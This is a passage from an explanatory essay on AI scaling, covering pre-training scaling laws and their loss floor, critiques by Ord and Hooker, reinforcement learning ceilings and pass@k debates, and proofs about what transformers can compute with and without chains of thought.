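To get a price in compute from the second formula, we need to know how much compute a model of a given size uses. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustments, so *C* ≈ 6*ND*. If a developer divides compute in the best way, both shrinking terms fall at the same rate, *C*^(−γ), where

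γ = αβ/(α + β)

This γ is the measured counterpart of exhaust speed in the rocket equation for loss.

| Fit | Floor | Exponent for compute | Effect of ten times the compute | Compute needed for halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | None | 0.050 | Whole loss falls 11% | About 1,000,000 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.154 | Loss above the floor falls 30% | About 90 times |
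| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.178 | Loss above the floor falls 34% | About 49 times |

Under the re-fitted formula, Chinchilla's loss is 1.97. Of this, 1.82 is the floor, and more compute can remove only the other 0.16 (the figures don't quite add up because of rounding). Using 49 times the compute would halve the removable part and bring the loss to 1.90, a fall of just 4%. A million times the compute would bring it to 1.83. No amount of compute could halve the loss, because half of 1.97 is far below the floor.

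The smaller exponent from 2020 is largely what we'd expect from fitting a straight line, on logarithmic axes, to a loss curve that has a floor. The slope of the total loss equals γ multiplied by the share of the loss that lies above the floor. With the re-fitted values, the slope is 0.05 when the loss is about 2.5 and falls to 0.014 at Chinchilla's loss. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different text and tokens, but it shows that, for the same models, halving the removable loss can take a relatively small increase in compute while halving the total loss takes a very large one.

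None of these constants is exact. The re-fit raises the floor from 1.69 to 1.82 and leaves Chinchilla with about 30% less removable loss than the original fit did. Extrapolation adds more error. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to low-compute runs and tested it on runs with up to 50 times the compute of any run in the fit. The errors grew with the gap in compute. *Skaling* (2026) offers a formula that combines features of the 2020 and 2022 versions. On one large set of runs, its error in predicting bigger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's, but it was hardly better on the most distant predictions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey of scaling research which found that estimates built from small models are unreliable. The formulas are useful for planning the next training run, but they are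 much weaker evidence about what would happen with a million times more compute.

### What the floor measures

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret *E* as the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty that would remain for an ideal predictor. It is a property of the text and doesn't correspond to a level of skill. Kaplan and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which someone adds a string of random tokens to every training passage. Every model's loss would rise by a constant amount, because no model can predict random tokens, but the models would be no worse at anything else. The gap between the loss and its floor would then be a better measure of progress, and even a small reduction in that gap might mean a large gain in quality.

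Reaching the floor can also require far more than human skill. Suppose a web page prints a 300-digit number followed by its two prime factors. The number determines the factors, so their digits add nothing to the entropy of the text. A model whose loss equaled the entropy would have to give those digits a probability of 1, which means factoring a number that today's best programs can't.

Researchers have no independent measurement of the entropy of web text, so they estimate *E* by extending the fitted curve. If transformers made some errors that no increase in size or data could remove, the fit would count those errors as part of *E*. Some of what researchers attribute to unpredictable text could therefore be a hard ceiling on transformers, which would support the critics. The fits provide no evidence that such errors exist, but they can't rule them out.

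### The scaling paradox

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay released by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people have misread the famous straight lines and that they are evidence of poor returns. He defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, so on the 2020 formula the compute required rises as the 20th power of accuracy, the number of parameters as the 13th and the data as the 11th. Computer scientists generally regard a problem as tractable if the resources it needs grow as a power of its size, but Ord points out that the powers they have in mind are rarely above 3. He also notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the model before, and says that people in most fields would certainly hope for an improvement from such an increase in resources.

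Ord is right that the compute needed for further improvement rises steeply, though the 20th power depends on his choice of scale. A loss of 6 is equivalent to guessing evenly among 403 tokens, and a loss of 3 to guessing among 20, so what he calls a doubling of accuracy also cuts the number of candidates twentyfold. If we instead measure the distance to the floor, the re-fitted formula makes compute rise as roughly the 5.6th power of improvement, which is much less than the 20th power but still well above the 3rd. Ord adds that the Chinchilla results look even worse than the earlier ones because their curve bends away from a power law. But the curve bends because some of the text is unpredictable, which puts a floor under the loss. The bend doesn't show that the predictable part has become harder to learn.

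His second argument concerns better algorithms. He cites estimates that training compute grew fourfold a year while improved methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Together, these would increase effective compute twelvefold a year. But he points out that better algorithms lower only the constant in front of the formula and don't change the exponent, which is like α in the rocket equation for loss.

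Ord does not conclude that AI companies are foolish to spend the money. The 2020 results showed that spending could increase a great deal before further increases became impossible, and that the returns were predictable. Like Altman, he notes that commercial value may rise fast enough to repay the spending. He also cites the human brain, which learns from far less data, as evidence that some other method could have a much better exponent.

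### Who has paid for the increases

Cheaper chips and better algorithms have only partly covered the rising cost, contrary to one reply to Ord. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, while training costs have climbed 3.5-fold a year. Most of the extra compute has therefore come from spending more money.

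If compute grows fivefold a year, developers need about two years and five months to reach the 49-fold increase that halves the removable loss. If better algorithms add another factor of three each year, the time falls to about seventeen months. Progress can therefore be rapid over time even when returns on resources are poor.

The factor of three is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that, from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. This is a 2.8-fold gain per year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The estimate also depends on the formula assumed. A version that considered only total compute treated a one-parameter model trained on 10²⁴ tokens as equal to a trillion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, and it predicted new results very badly.

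Another difficulty is that the value of many improvements depends on how much compute is used. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* separates advances that help at any scale from those that help only with a lot of compute. The transformer is in the second group, and at large scale it is worth a 10- to 50-fold increase in compute, far more than the improvements that also help small models.

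This weakens Ord's claim that algorithms change only the constant. Suppose a new design performs the same as the old one in a small training run, but with ten thousand times the compute it matches what the old design would achieve with a hundred thousand times. Over that range, each tenfold increase in compute for the new design is equivalent to an increase of 10^1.25, or about 18 times, for the old one. The effective exponent rises by a quarter, so the new design makes the curve less steep as well as moving it. Nobody knows how many future advances will be like this, or whether the advantage would keep growing beyond the range researchers have tested.

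Theory allows for larger exponents than Hoffmann and colleagues measured. They note that mathematicians expect the size term to shrink as 1/*N*^0.5 for simple two-layer networks, and that the standard lower bound for the data term is 1/*D*^0.5. They urged researchers to raise the measured exponents. If both reached 0.5, γ would be 0.25 and halving the removable loss would take 16 times the compute. The theoretical results come from much simpler settings than a large transformer, so 0.5 is a useful comparison but not an established maximum.

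### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who formerly led research at the AI company Cohere, believes that easy gains from size are ending. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she compares small models with older, larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. Hooker finds the same pattern across two years of entries on a public leaderboard. She credits methods that add little training compute, including fine-tuning on instructions, distillation and chains of thought.

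However, parameter count is a poor measure of training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, explains that developers now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheap to run. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on about 3.5 trillion. By the 6*ND* rule, Falcon used only about five times as much training compute, although it had over twenty times as many parameters.

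Hooker's point still holds after this correction. On the re-fitted Chinchilla formula, Falcon should still have been ahead, with 0.11 of removable loss against 0.20 for Llama. Falcon must have lost because of factors the formula leaves out, such as data quality and post-training. But Meta also used its new recipe on a 70-billion-parameter model, which did better than the 8-billion-parameter one. The comparisons across years show that recipes have improved a great deal, but not that size has stopped helping when the recipe stays the same.

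Hooker also has a financial stake. Fortune (2026) reports that her company, Adaption Labs, has raised seed funding to build models that learn continuously, a bet against the industry's faith in scale. In a 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, she had already questioned whether bigger is always better.

### From loss to ability

Hooker's more fundamental objection is that scaling laws reliably predict only the loss. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, by Philipp Dubach, quotes her as calling the results on practical tasks "murky or inconsistent". In one exception, OpenAI found that its models' success on a set of programming problems also followed a power law. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expressed that curve in terms of cost. A $10 million model would solve a problem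 64% of the time and a $100 million model 74%. Extending the curve gave about 80% for a billion dollars and just over 91% for a trillion.

When Lohn published these figures, the record was already 94.4%. Developers had reached it by finding better ways to use GPT-4, which he assumed had cost $100 million to train. His projection increased only pre-training and held everything else fixed. It may have been right about what more pre-training alone would achieve, but it couldn't predict what a whole system could do.

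Lohn also explains how a small improvement can suddenly make a task possible. A model writes the answer to a multiplication problem one digit at a time, and one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. A model that gets each digit right 90% of the time will get a 20-digit answer fully right 12% of the time. At 99% per digit, it will do so 82% of the time. Someone who checked only complete answers would see the ability appear abruptly, even though accuracy per digit had improved steadily. Lohn thinks this explains many apparent jumps in ability.

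Other jumps may be real but not show up in the average loss. In a theory by the physicist Eric Michaud and colleagues, a model's knowledge consists of a very large number of separate skills, and the model learns the most commonly needed ones first. If the *k*th most commonly needed skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(1+*s*), a model that has learned the first *n* skills has a remaining loss proportional to 1/*n*^*s*. The model learns each skill all at once, but there are so many skills that the total loss falls smoothly along a power law. The exponent then comes from the data, and depends on how quickly the skills become rarer.

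Under this theory, small changes in loss can matter a great deal. If each skill uses a fixed number of parameters, *s* equals the exponent for model size, about 0.35, and halving the removable loss requires about seven times as many skills. For a model like Chinchilla, that halving would lower the total loss by only 4%. The theory is a simplification, since real skills overlap and depend on one another, and a good fit to the loss does not prove that the theory describes what happens inside a network.

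Claims about scaling also become hard to test when they link loss to ability. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis, that error falls as a power of compute, from a strong version, that new cognitive abilities emerge as error falls. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an influential essay about GPT-3 by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, defends the strong version. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that only the weak version is falsifiable, because the strong one doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when.

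Michaud's picture suggests that a skill that text requires a tenth as often as another would be about 5.5 times further down the list. Since the best model size grows roughly as the square root of compute, reaching it would take about 30 times the compute. Rare skills would therefore take far more compute than common ones, even if they were no harder in themselves. An ability that almost never helps to predict the next token could be out of reach for pre-training with any realistic amount of compute, while a developer who rewarded it directly might obtain it with much less.

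## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning: whether they raise the ceiling

Reinforcement learning (RL) can reward a skill directly if software can check the results. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 model showed large gains from RL in mathematics and programming, and developers have since multiplied the compute they use for it. Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. In one very large experiment, the gains from RL plateaued at a level that depended on the model and the training recipe.

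### Learning from right and wrong answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes a group of answers to one problem, often 8 or 16, and a checker scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable, and the process repeats on more problems with the updated model.

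The size of each adjustment depends on the rest of the group. In a common version, the software subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If seven of the eight are right, each right answer gets only +0.38.

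If all eight fail, every score equals the average and every weight is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model then learns nothing from the problems beyond its present ability. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts gets a right answer in about one in 125 groups of eight. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, that falls to about one group in 125,000. RL has produced Go programs that play far better than any person, but a Go program can play against itself, so one side wins every game, while attempts at a hard maths problem may all fail.

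### Two ways to spend compute on an answer

Once training is over, a user can spend inference compute on a longer chain of thought or on more attempts. In a longer chain, the model can check a step, notice a mistake and try another method, and it can carry out computations that don't fit into one pass through its layers. Separate attempts can't build on one another, but they can all run at the same time. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

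1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The average of this chance over a set of problems is called pass@*k*.

More attempts bring the same kind of diminishing returns as other uses of compute. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter base model on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a contest for strong high-school students. The model scored 7.4% with one attempt, 26.4% with 16 and 53.3% with 256. Each doubling of attempts added four to six points, except the last, which added ten.

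Pass@*k* is a realistic measure only when somebody can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, as with a program that has good tests or a proof that software can check. Otherwise the user has to choose in some other way, such as taking the most common answer, which fails whenever the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

### A ceiling measured for one training recipe

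Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to find out what happens when RL gets more compute. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 maths problems, going over the same problems repeatedly. The team regularly tested the model on 1,000 similar problems that it had held back, with 16 attempts at each, and recorded the share of attempts that were right. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

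*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*)

*R* is the pass rate after an amount *C* of RL compute, and *R*₀ is the starting pass rate. *A* is the asymptote, which the curve approaches but never passes. *C*ₘ is the compute that produces half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

For the team's standard recipe, *A* was 0.61, *C*ₘ about 2,500 GPU-hours and *B* 1.92. With those values, 25,000 GPU-hours deliver almost 99% of the possible gain, and no amount of further training takes the pass rate above 61%. Ten times the compute removes nearly all of the remaining gap to the ceiling, whereas in pre-training it removes about a third of the removable loss.

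To test the curve, the team fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a larger run, then continued the run to 100,000. The pass rate followed the prediction and levelled off near 65%. The estimated ceiling depended heavily on the formula. A power law of the kind used for pre-training, fitted to the same first half, gave a ceiling of 100%, which fell to 74% when the team left out more of the early results. The S-curve gave 64.5% both times.

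Several changes moved the ceiling itself:

| Setting | Fitted ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8-billion-parameter model | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| More answers per training step, 2,048 against 768 | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| Larger model | 71.0% | 4,242 |

Repeated runs of the standard recipe gave ceilings within about two points of one another, so the differences in the table are probably real. The larger model, Llama-4 Scout, uses about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. It overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute. Longer answers and bigger training steps gave worse results early on but better results later, so a short trial would have led to the wrong choice.

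The details of the algorithm had less consistent effects. In an early recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and a different formula for the adjustments also raised it. But when the team combined all its improvements and then undid them one at a time, the ceiling hardly moved and training mostly became less efficient. How the software averaged the adjustments or scaled the scores mainly affected speed. The team is inconsistent about one method, which sends each updated model straight back to answering problems. In the main text, they report that it improves efficiency with a similar ceiling, but in the appendix they list it among the few changes that shift the ceiling.

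More of the same training doesn't get past this ceiling, but the formula holds for a fixed model and a fixed set of training data, and developers change both. The 61% is also a success rate on one collection of problems, so it doesn't measure how hard a problem the model could learn to solve. The experiment shows that adding RL compute alone can quickly stop improving results, and that a larger model or longer answers can then help. The most useful formula here would predict the ceiling from pre-training compute, model size and the amount of RL data, but Khatri and colleagues leave that for future work.

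### Whether the base model already had the answers

We'd expect the ceiling to rise with the size of the pre-trained model if RL mainly draws out abilities that pre-training has already produced. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing base models with their RL-trained versions, both with one attempt per problem and with many.

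Suppose a test has one easy problem and one hard one. The base model solves the easy problem in 20% of attempts and the hard one in 1%. After RL, the model solves the easy problem in 80% of attempts and never solves the hard one. With one attempt at each, the average score rises from 10.5% to 40%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves the easy problem and has a 92% chance of solving the hard one, for an average of 96%. The trained model reaches only 50%, because it still never solves the hard problem. In this example, RL makes the model much more reliable on a single attempt but reduces the number of problems it can solve.

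Yue and colleagues found this reversal in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one maths collection, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. But distillation from a stronger model raised the score at every number of attempts, which suggests that the distilled model had learned methods it didn't have before.

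Lucky guesses could explain part of the base models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. The team therefore read the chains of thought behind right answers to the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound chain for five of the six problems the team could judge, and the trained model had one for four of six. The reversal also appeared in programming, where guessing is less of a worry because an answer has to pass every test.

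The results are hard to dismiss for the models tested, but "already in the base model" is ambiguous. A language model gives every token some probability, so it could produce any possible answer given unlimited attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on 128 to about 1,000 attempts, which is a practical number to run. Their boundary therefore marks what a model finds within a limited number of attempts and isn't a hard ceiling. They also leave open whether much longer RL could eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do.

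A reply came within weeks from ProRL, a project of May 2025. According to Khatri and colleagues, it trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks. To keep training stable, its developers penalised large departures from an earlier version of the model and periodically reset that reference, among other measures. They reported solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities, and on some tests the small model rivalled larger ones. Khatri and colleagues trained for about six times as long, but their results don't settle the argument because they measured average success rather than pass@*k*.

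### Gains hidden behind losses

The newest studies suggest that RL can add and destroy abilities in the same run. Chen and colleagues explain how. If a model solves a training problem in one of eight attempts, its success rate on that problem is probably around one in eight, so 256 attempts would almost certainly include a right answer. Further training can't improve pass@256 on that problem, but it keeps concentrating probability on the approaches the model already uses most, and rarer ones that other problems need may disappear. In their experiment, extending training from 5 passes through the data to 20 raised the one-attempt score on two maths collections from 37.3% to 37.7% but cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

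After the same training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. The newly solved problems may still have been within the base model's reach, because a problem it solves once in a thousand attempts would go unsolved in 256 attempts 77% of the time. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. Their version of RL could learn from such problems because it gives every wrong answer a negative score, which makes the model less likely to repeat failed approaches even when it has no correct answer to learn from.

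Their final method concentrates training on problems with few or no successes. On AIME 2025, it raised pass@256 from the base model's 53.3% to 63.3%, or from 16 to 19 of the 30 problems. On three other collections, it matched the base model or beat it by less than half a percentage point. The method largely prevents the losses, but the evidence that it adds abilities is limited and comes from models with about 7 billion parameters.

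Cai and colleagues report a larger expansion, with help from a teacher. They first identified the problems a model could solve only after many attempts or not at all. Before each of three rounds of RL, they trained the model on the teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of what it could solve. Across five models, pass@256 ended an average of 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. This small amount of teaching was enough for RL to start making progress on problems from which the model would otherwise have learned nothing. But the teacher supplied the missing ideas, so the result is better evidence that RL can build on a new idea than that it can find one.

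Other work from 2026 still treats the base model as the limit. *AGPO* (2026) describes RL as raising the probability of correct solutions the base model can already produce. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that RL causes losses mainly on problems the base model rarely solves, because training can settle on a wrong approach before a right one has come up. Its proposed remedy protects those rare solutions but isn't meant to discover new ones.

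*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two camps. If a problem takes 30 steps and a model gets each step right 70% of the time, it will solve the whole problem about twice in 100,000 attempts. The chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is less than 1%. If RL on shorter problems raises the reliability of each step to 95%, the model will solve the 30-step problem in 21% of attempts. RL has then made a practically unsolvable problem solvable by improving only skills the model already had. On this account, evidence that RL sharpens existing skills doesn't show that it leaves the ceiling unchanged. Such sharpening would still not help with a problem that needs a step the model never takes.

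### What more RL costs

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, who had called the returns to pre-training poor, judged the returns to RL to be worse. He compared two charts that OpenAI had published with o1, one for RL compute and one for inference compute. In both, the score on an AIME test rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. A hundredfold increase in inference compute took the score from about 20% to 80%. Ord finds that pattern for a variety of models and tests, though some level off earlier. The line for RL was half as steep, so the same rise would need 10,000 times the RL compute. OpenAI's later chart for o1 and its successor o3 is consistent with this, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. As a rule of thumb, ten times the RL compute raises the score about as much as three times the inference compute.

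One reason is that the model learns little from each answer. In pre-training it gets a correction for every token, whereas in RL it may generate 12,000 tokens and receive only a signal of whether the result was right. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training.

Ord then asked how much RL compute it would take to match a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which he estimates used about 100 times the pre-training compute. Existing estimates equate that with about 1,000 times the inference compute, which by his rule means a million times the RL compute. Early increases added little to total compute because RL started as a tiny share of it. If RL starts at 1% of pre-training compute, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by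 5.5. Ord thought that xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that its rivals were not far behind. He expected perhaps one more jump from RL. After that, most further gains from compute would have to come from inference, which companies pay for every time a model is used.

Critics replied that xAI's chart has no numbers and that RL for language models is too new to treat its present efficiency as fixed. Better recipes could reach the same scores with less compute, as they did in Khatri and colleagues' experiments. A defender of Ord answered that hope for an unspecified discovery is no basis for a forecast. That is a fair reply to people who simply assume that the trend will continue, but the improved recipes already exist. Ord's million-fold figure multiplies several rough estimates, so it could be wrong by a large factor. His more basic point doesn't depend on the exact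 number: once RL takes up a large part of the training budget, scaling it further adds substantially to the total compute.

His slow, steady line looks very different from the S-curve that Khatri and colleagues measured, on which the model goes from 20% to 80% of its total gain with about four times the compute. Perhaps companies change the model, the problems and the recipe as they scale up, moving to a higher S-curve before the current one flattens. A series of such curves could look like one long line. OpenAI hasn't published enough about its training to show whether this happened.

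Leading systems have kept improving through 2026, but this is weaker evidence against Ord than it may seem, since he allowed for another jump from RL and expected longer reasoning to bring further gains. A proper test of his forecast would compare models at the same answer length and count the compute used in each phase of training, but companies rarely publish those figures. Falling prices also reduce the cost burden he describes. If the cost of a given level of ability falls tenfold a year, as Sam Altman claims, then in two years a hundred times as much inference would cost the same as the original amount does today.

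### More fuel or a new stage

Like a new rocket stage, RL builds on what came before it, and at first small amounts of it brought gains at a far lower cost than a larger pre-training run. But the level RL reaches depends on the model it starts from, as the ceilings of 61% and 71% show, whereas a second rocket stage adds the same speed however fast the first was going. Within one recipe, performance soon levels off as spending on RL increases.

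Extra inference compute also has diminishing returns, but RL made it much more useful. Ord estimates that o1-style training let models make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer, and that the added length raised their scores more than the improvement at a fixed length did. He thinks the longer chains mainly give a model more time to solve a problem and don't make it more intelligent. But making good use of a long chain is itself an ability, and the training brought it out.

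The best argument that RL is a new stage is that it can be repeated. Developers can use the answers of RL-trained models to train a better base model and then apply RL again. The base model would then limit each round but not the whole series. DeepSeek already does part of this when it distils several RL-trained experts into one model. Cai and colleagues' three rounds are a small but encouraging example, though each used help from a teacher. If many rounds without a stronger teacher kept enlarging the set of problems a model can solve, RL would be adding abilities of its own. If the gains faded despite larger models and fresh problems, that would be much better evidence of a ceiling on current methods than the 61% figure from a single recipe.

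## What a transformer can compute in one pass and in many

The fixed number of layers in a transformer is one of the few proposed limits on AI that researchers can study with proofs as well as measurements. They have shown that a transformer answering in a single pass can do only a restricted kind of computation, which probably excludes some simple step-by-step problems once the input is long enough. They have also shown that this restriction disappears when the model can write down enough intermediate results and read them back.

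### Layers as a limit on serial steps

Each layer of a transformer updates all the tokens at the same time, using only results from the layer below. So when every step of a calculation needs the result of the one before, a single pass can't carry out many more steps than the model has layers. In a model with 80 layers, doubling the length of the input doubles the number of updates in each layer, but the updates still happen in only 80 rounds.

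Computer scientists analyse this kind of computation with circuits made of logic gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if any of them is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its input. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path through it, which corresponds to the number of serial steps. TC⁰ is the class of problems that these circuits can solve when their depth is the same for every input length and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. Such circuits can multiply and divide very long numbers. Without majority gates, the class shrinks to AC⁰, whose circuits can't tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s (the parity problem).

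In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey where transformers fit among these classes. They note that nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as a power of the input length. Any claim that a problem in P lies outside TC⁰ therefore depends on a conjecture, which most specialists accept.

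### What a single pass cannot do

One of the first proofs, in Michael Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019), concerned transformers with "hard" attention, which reads only the position with the highest relevance score. Hahn showed that they can't compute parity for every input length, or check whether two kinds of brackets match up. The proof fixes a few input symbols so that they attract the attention and the output depends on only a few of the remaining symbols. Flipping any of the others changes the parity but not the output. Real models use soft attention, which mixes information from many positions, and other researchers have since trained or built transformers that handle both problems reliably at practical lengths.

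*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) uses a more realistic model, with soft attention and numbers whose precision grows only as the logarithm of the input length. That is enough precision to label each position (20 bits can number a million tokens). A circuit of fixed depth can carry out the arithmetic in one layer, and the number of layers is fixed, so everything the transformer can solve in one pass is in TC⁰. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, any such transformer will fail at some list lengths to decide in one pass whether a list of simple if-then rules leads to a contradiction.

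Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that this limit results from parallelism. Transformers are practical to train on huge datasets because they process all tokens at once, and any equally parallel design would probably have similar limits. Merrill and Sabharwal also point out that their result applies only to sufficiently long inputs and doesn't cover a model that reads its own output.

A more everyday operation is the subject of a theorem by Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*. Suppose a prompt lists everyone's mother, then lists each mother's profession, and asks for the profession of John's mother. In a transformer with a single layer, the attention heads (the parts that carry information between positions) have to summarise the list of professions before the layer has worked out who John's mother is. Each of the *H* heads passes on *d*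 + 1 numbers of *p* bits. Describing the professions of *n* women, with *n* possible professions, takes about *n* log₂ *n* bits, so if

*H*(*d* + 1)*p* < *n* log₂ *n*

some of the information gets lost and the layer must answer some questions wrongly. With 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, this happens once the list has more than about 14,000 women. At twice that length, the theorem implies that the layer gets at least 18% of questions wrong, averaged over random lists.

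The proof doesn't apply to two layers, because the first can look up the mother and the second her profession. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the result to longer compositions and any fixed number of layers, without relying on a conjecture. The extended result requires *Hdp* to be at most *n* raised to the exponent 2^(−4*L*), where *L* is the number of layers. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, and a model as wide as the one above would meet the condition only when *n* exceeded 10^1,300. The theorem therefore establishes a limit in principle, but it doesn't apply to any input that a computer could store.

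### Tracking five objects

A simple puzzle illustrates what a transformer probably can't do in a single pass. Five balls, A to E, start in positions 1 to 5, and each move swaps the balls in two positions.

| Instruction | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Swap positions 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 4 | D C A B E |
| Swap positions 3 and 5 | D C E B A |

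Ball A ends in position 5. The order of the swaps matters, so counting how often each one occurs isn't enough to find the final arrangement. Doing the first two in the opposite order would have arranged the first three balls as C A B instead of B C A.

A team could still share the work. One person finds the combined effect of swaps 1 and 2, another does the same for swaps 3 and 4, and the team then combines these results in pairs until one is left. This takes 10 rounds for a thousand swaps and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, but a given transformer has a fixed number of layers.

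No one has found a method that needs the same number of rounds for every length, and a theorem David Barrington proved in 1986 gives a reason to doubt that one exists. He showed how to turn any logical formula into a sequence of shuffles of five objects. An AND gate, for example, can be built from two shuffles, *a* and *b*, in the sequence "do *a*, do *b*, undo *a*, undo *b*". If we leave out either shuffle and its undoing, the other is undone and the objects return to their original order. They can end up in a new order only when both shuffles are present. With five objects, sequences like this can be nested to any depth and still change the order, but with four or fewer, repeated nesting eventually leaves everything where it started.

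A method for tracking five objects in a fixed number of rounds could therefore also evaluate every logical formula in a fixed number of rounds. TC⁰ would then equal NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ is larger, but no one has proved it.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this conjecture by assuming less precise arithmetic. If the network's numbers have a fixed number of bits and it rounds after every addition, as real hardware does, a single pass can solve only problems in AC⁰. Tracking swaps is provably outside AC⁰, because when each instruction either repeats the same swap or does nothing, the final order depends on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which is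 the parity problem. Even this proof is about inputs that grow without limit, and doesn't give a length at which a real model must fail.

### Writing down each arrangement

A model that writes a chain of thought can solve the puzzle one swap at a time. At each step it reads the latest arrangement and the next swap, then writes the new arrangement. There are 120 possible arrangements and 10 possible swaps, so it has to learn only 1,200 cases, however long the list is. Each new arrangement goes back in at the first layer, so the next step can use all the layers again.

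Li and colleagues tested this by training small transformers on sequences of shuffles. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing among five objects. Models that wrote out the intermediate arrangements learned the task well. To check whether the benefit came from the extra information in training, the team also trained models to predict the same intermediate results without being able to read them back. Those models did much worse, which suggests that the written steps helped mainly as working memory.

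The same approach works for more than shuffles. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer writing *T* tokens can imitate any circuit with *T* gates by computing one gate per token. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves a similar result for Turing machines. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and it reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. The transformer records each of the machine's moves. To read a cell of the tape, it adds up the past moves to get the machine's current position, then looks for the last time the machine was there. The proof uses an idealised form of attention and a small change to how the network rescales its numbers.

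How much a chain of thought adds depends on how its length grows with the length *n* of the input:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Little or nothing more |
| Proportional to *n* | Tracking anything with a fixed number of states, including the five balls |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |
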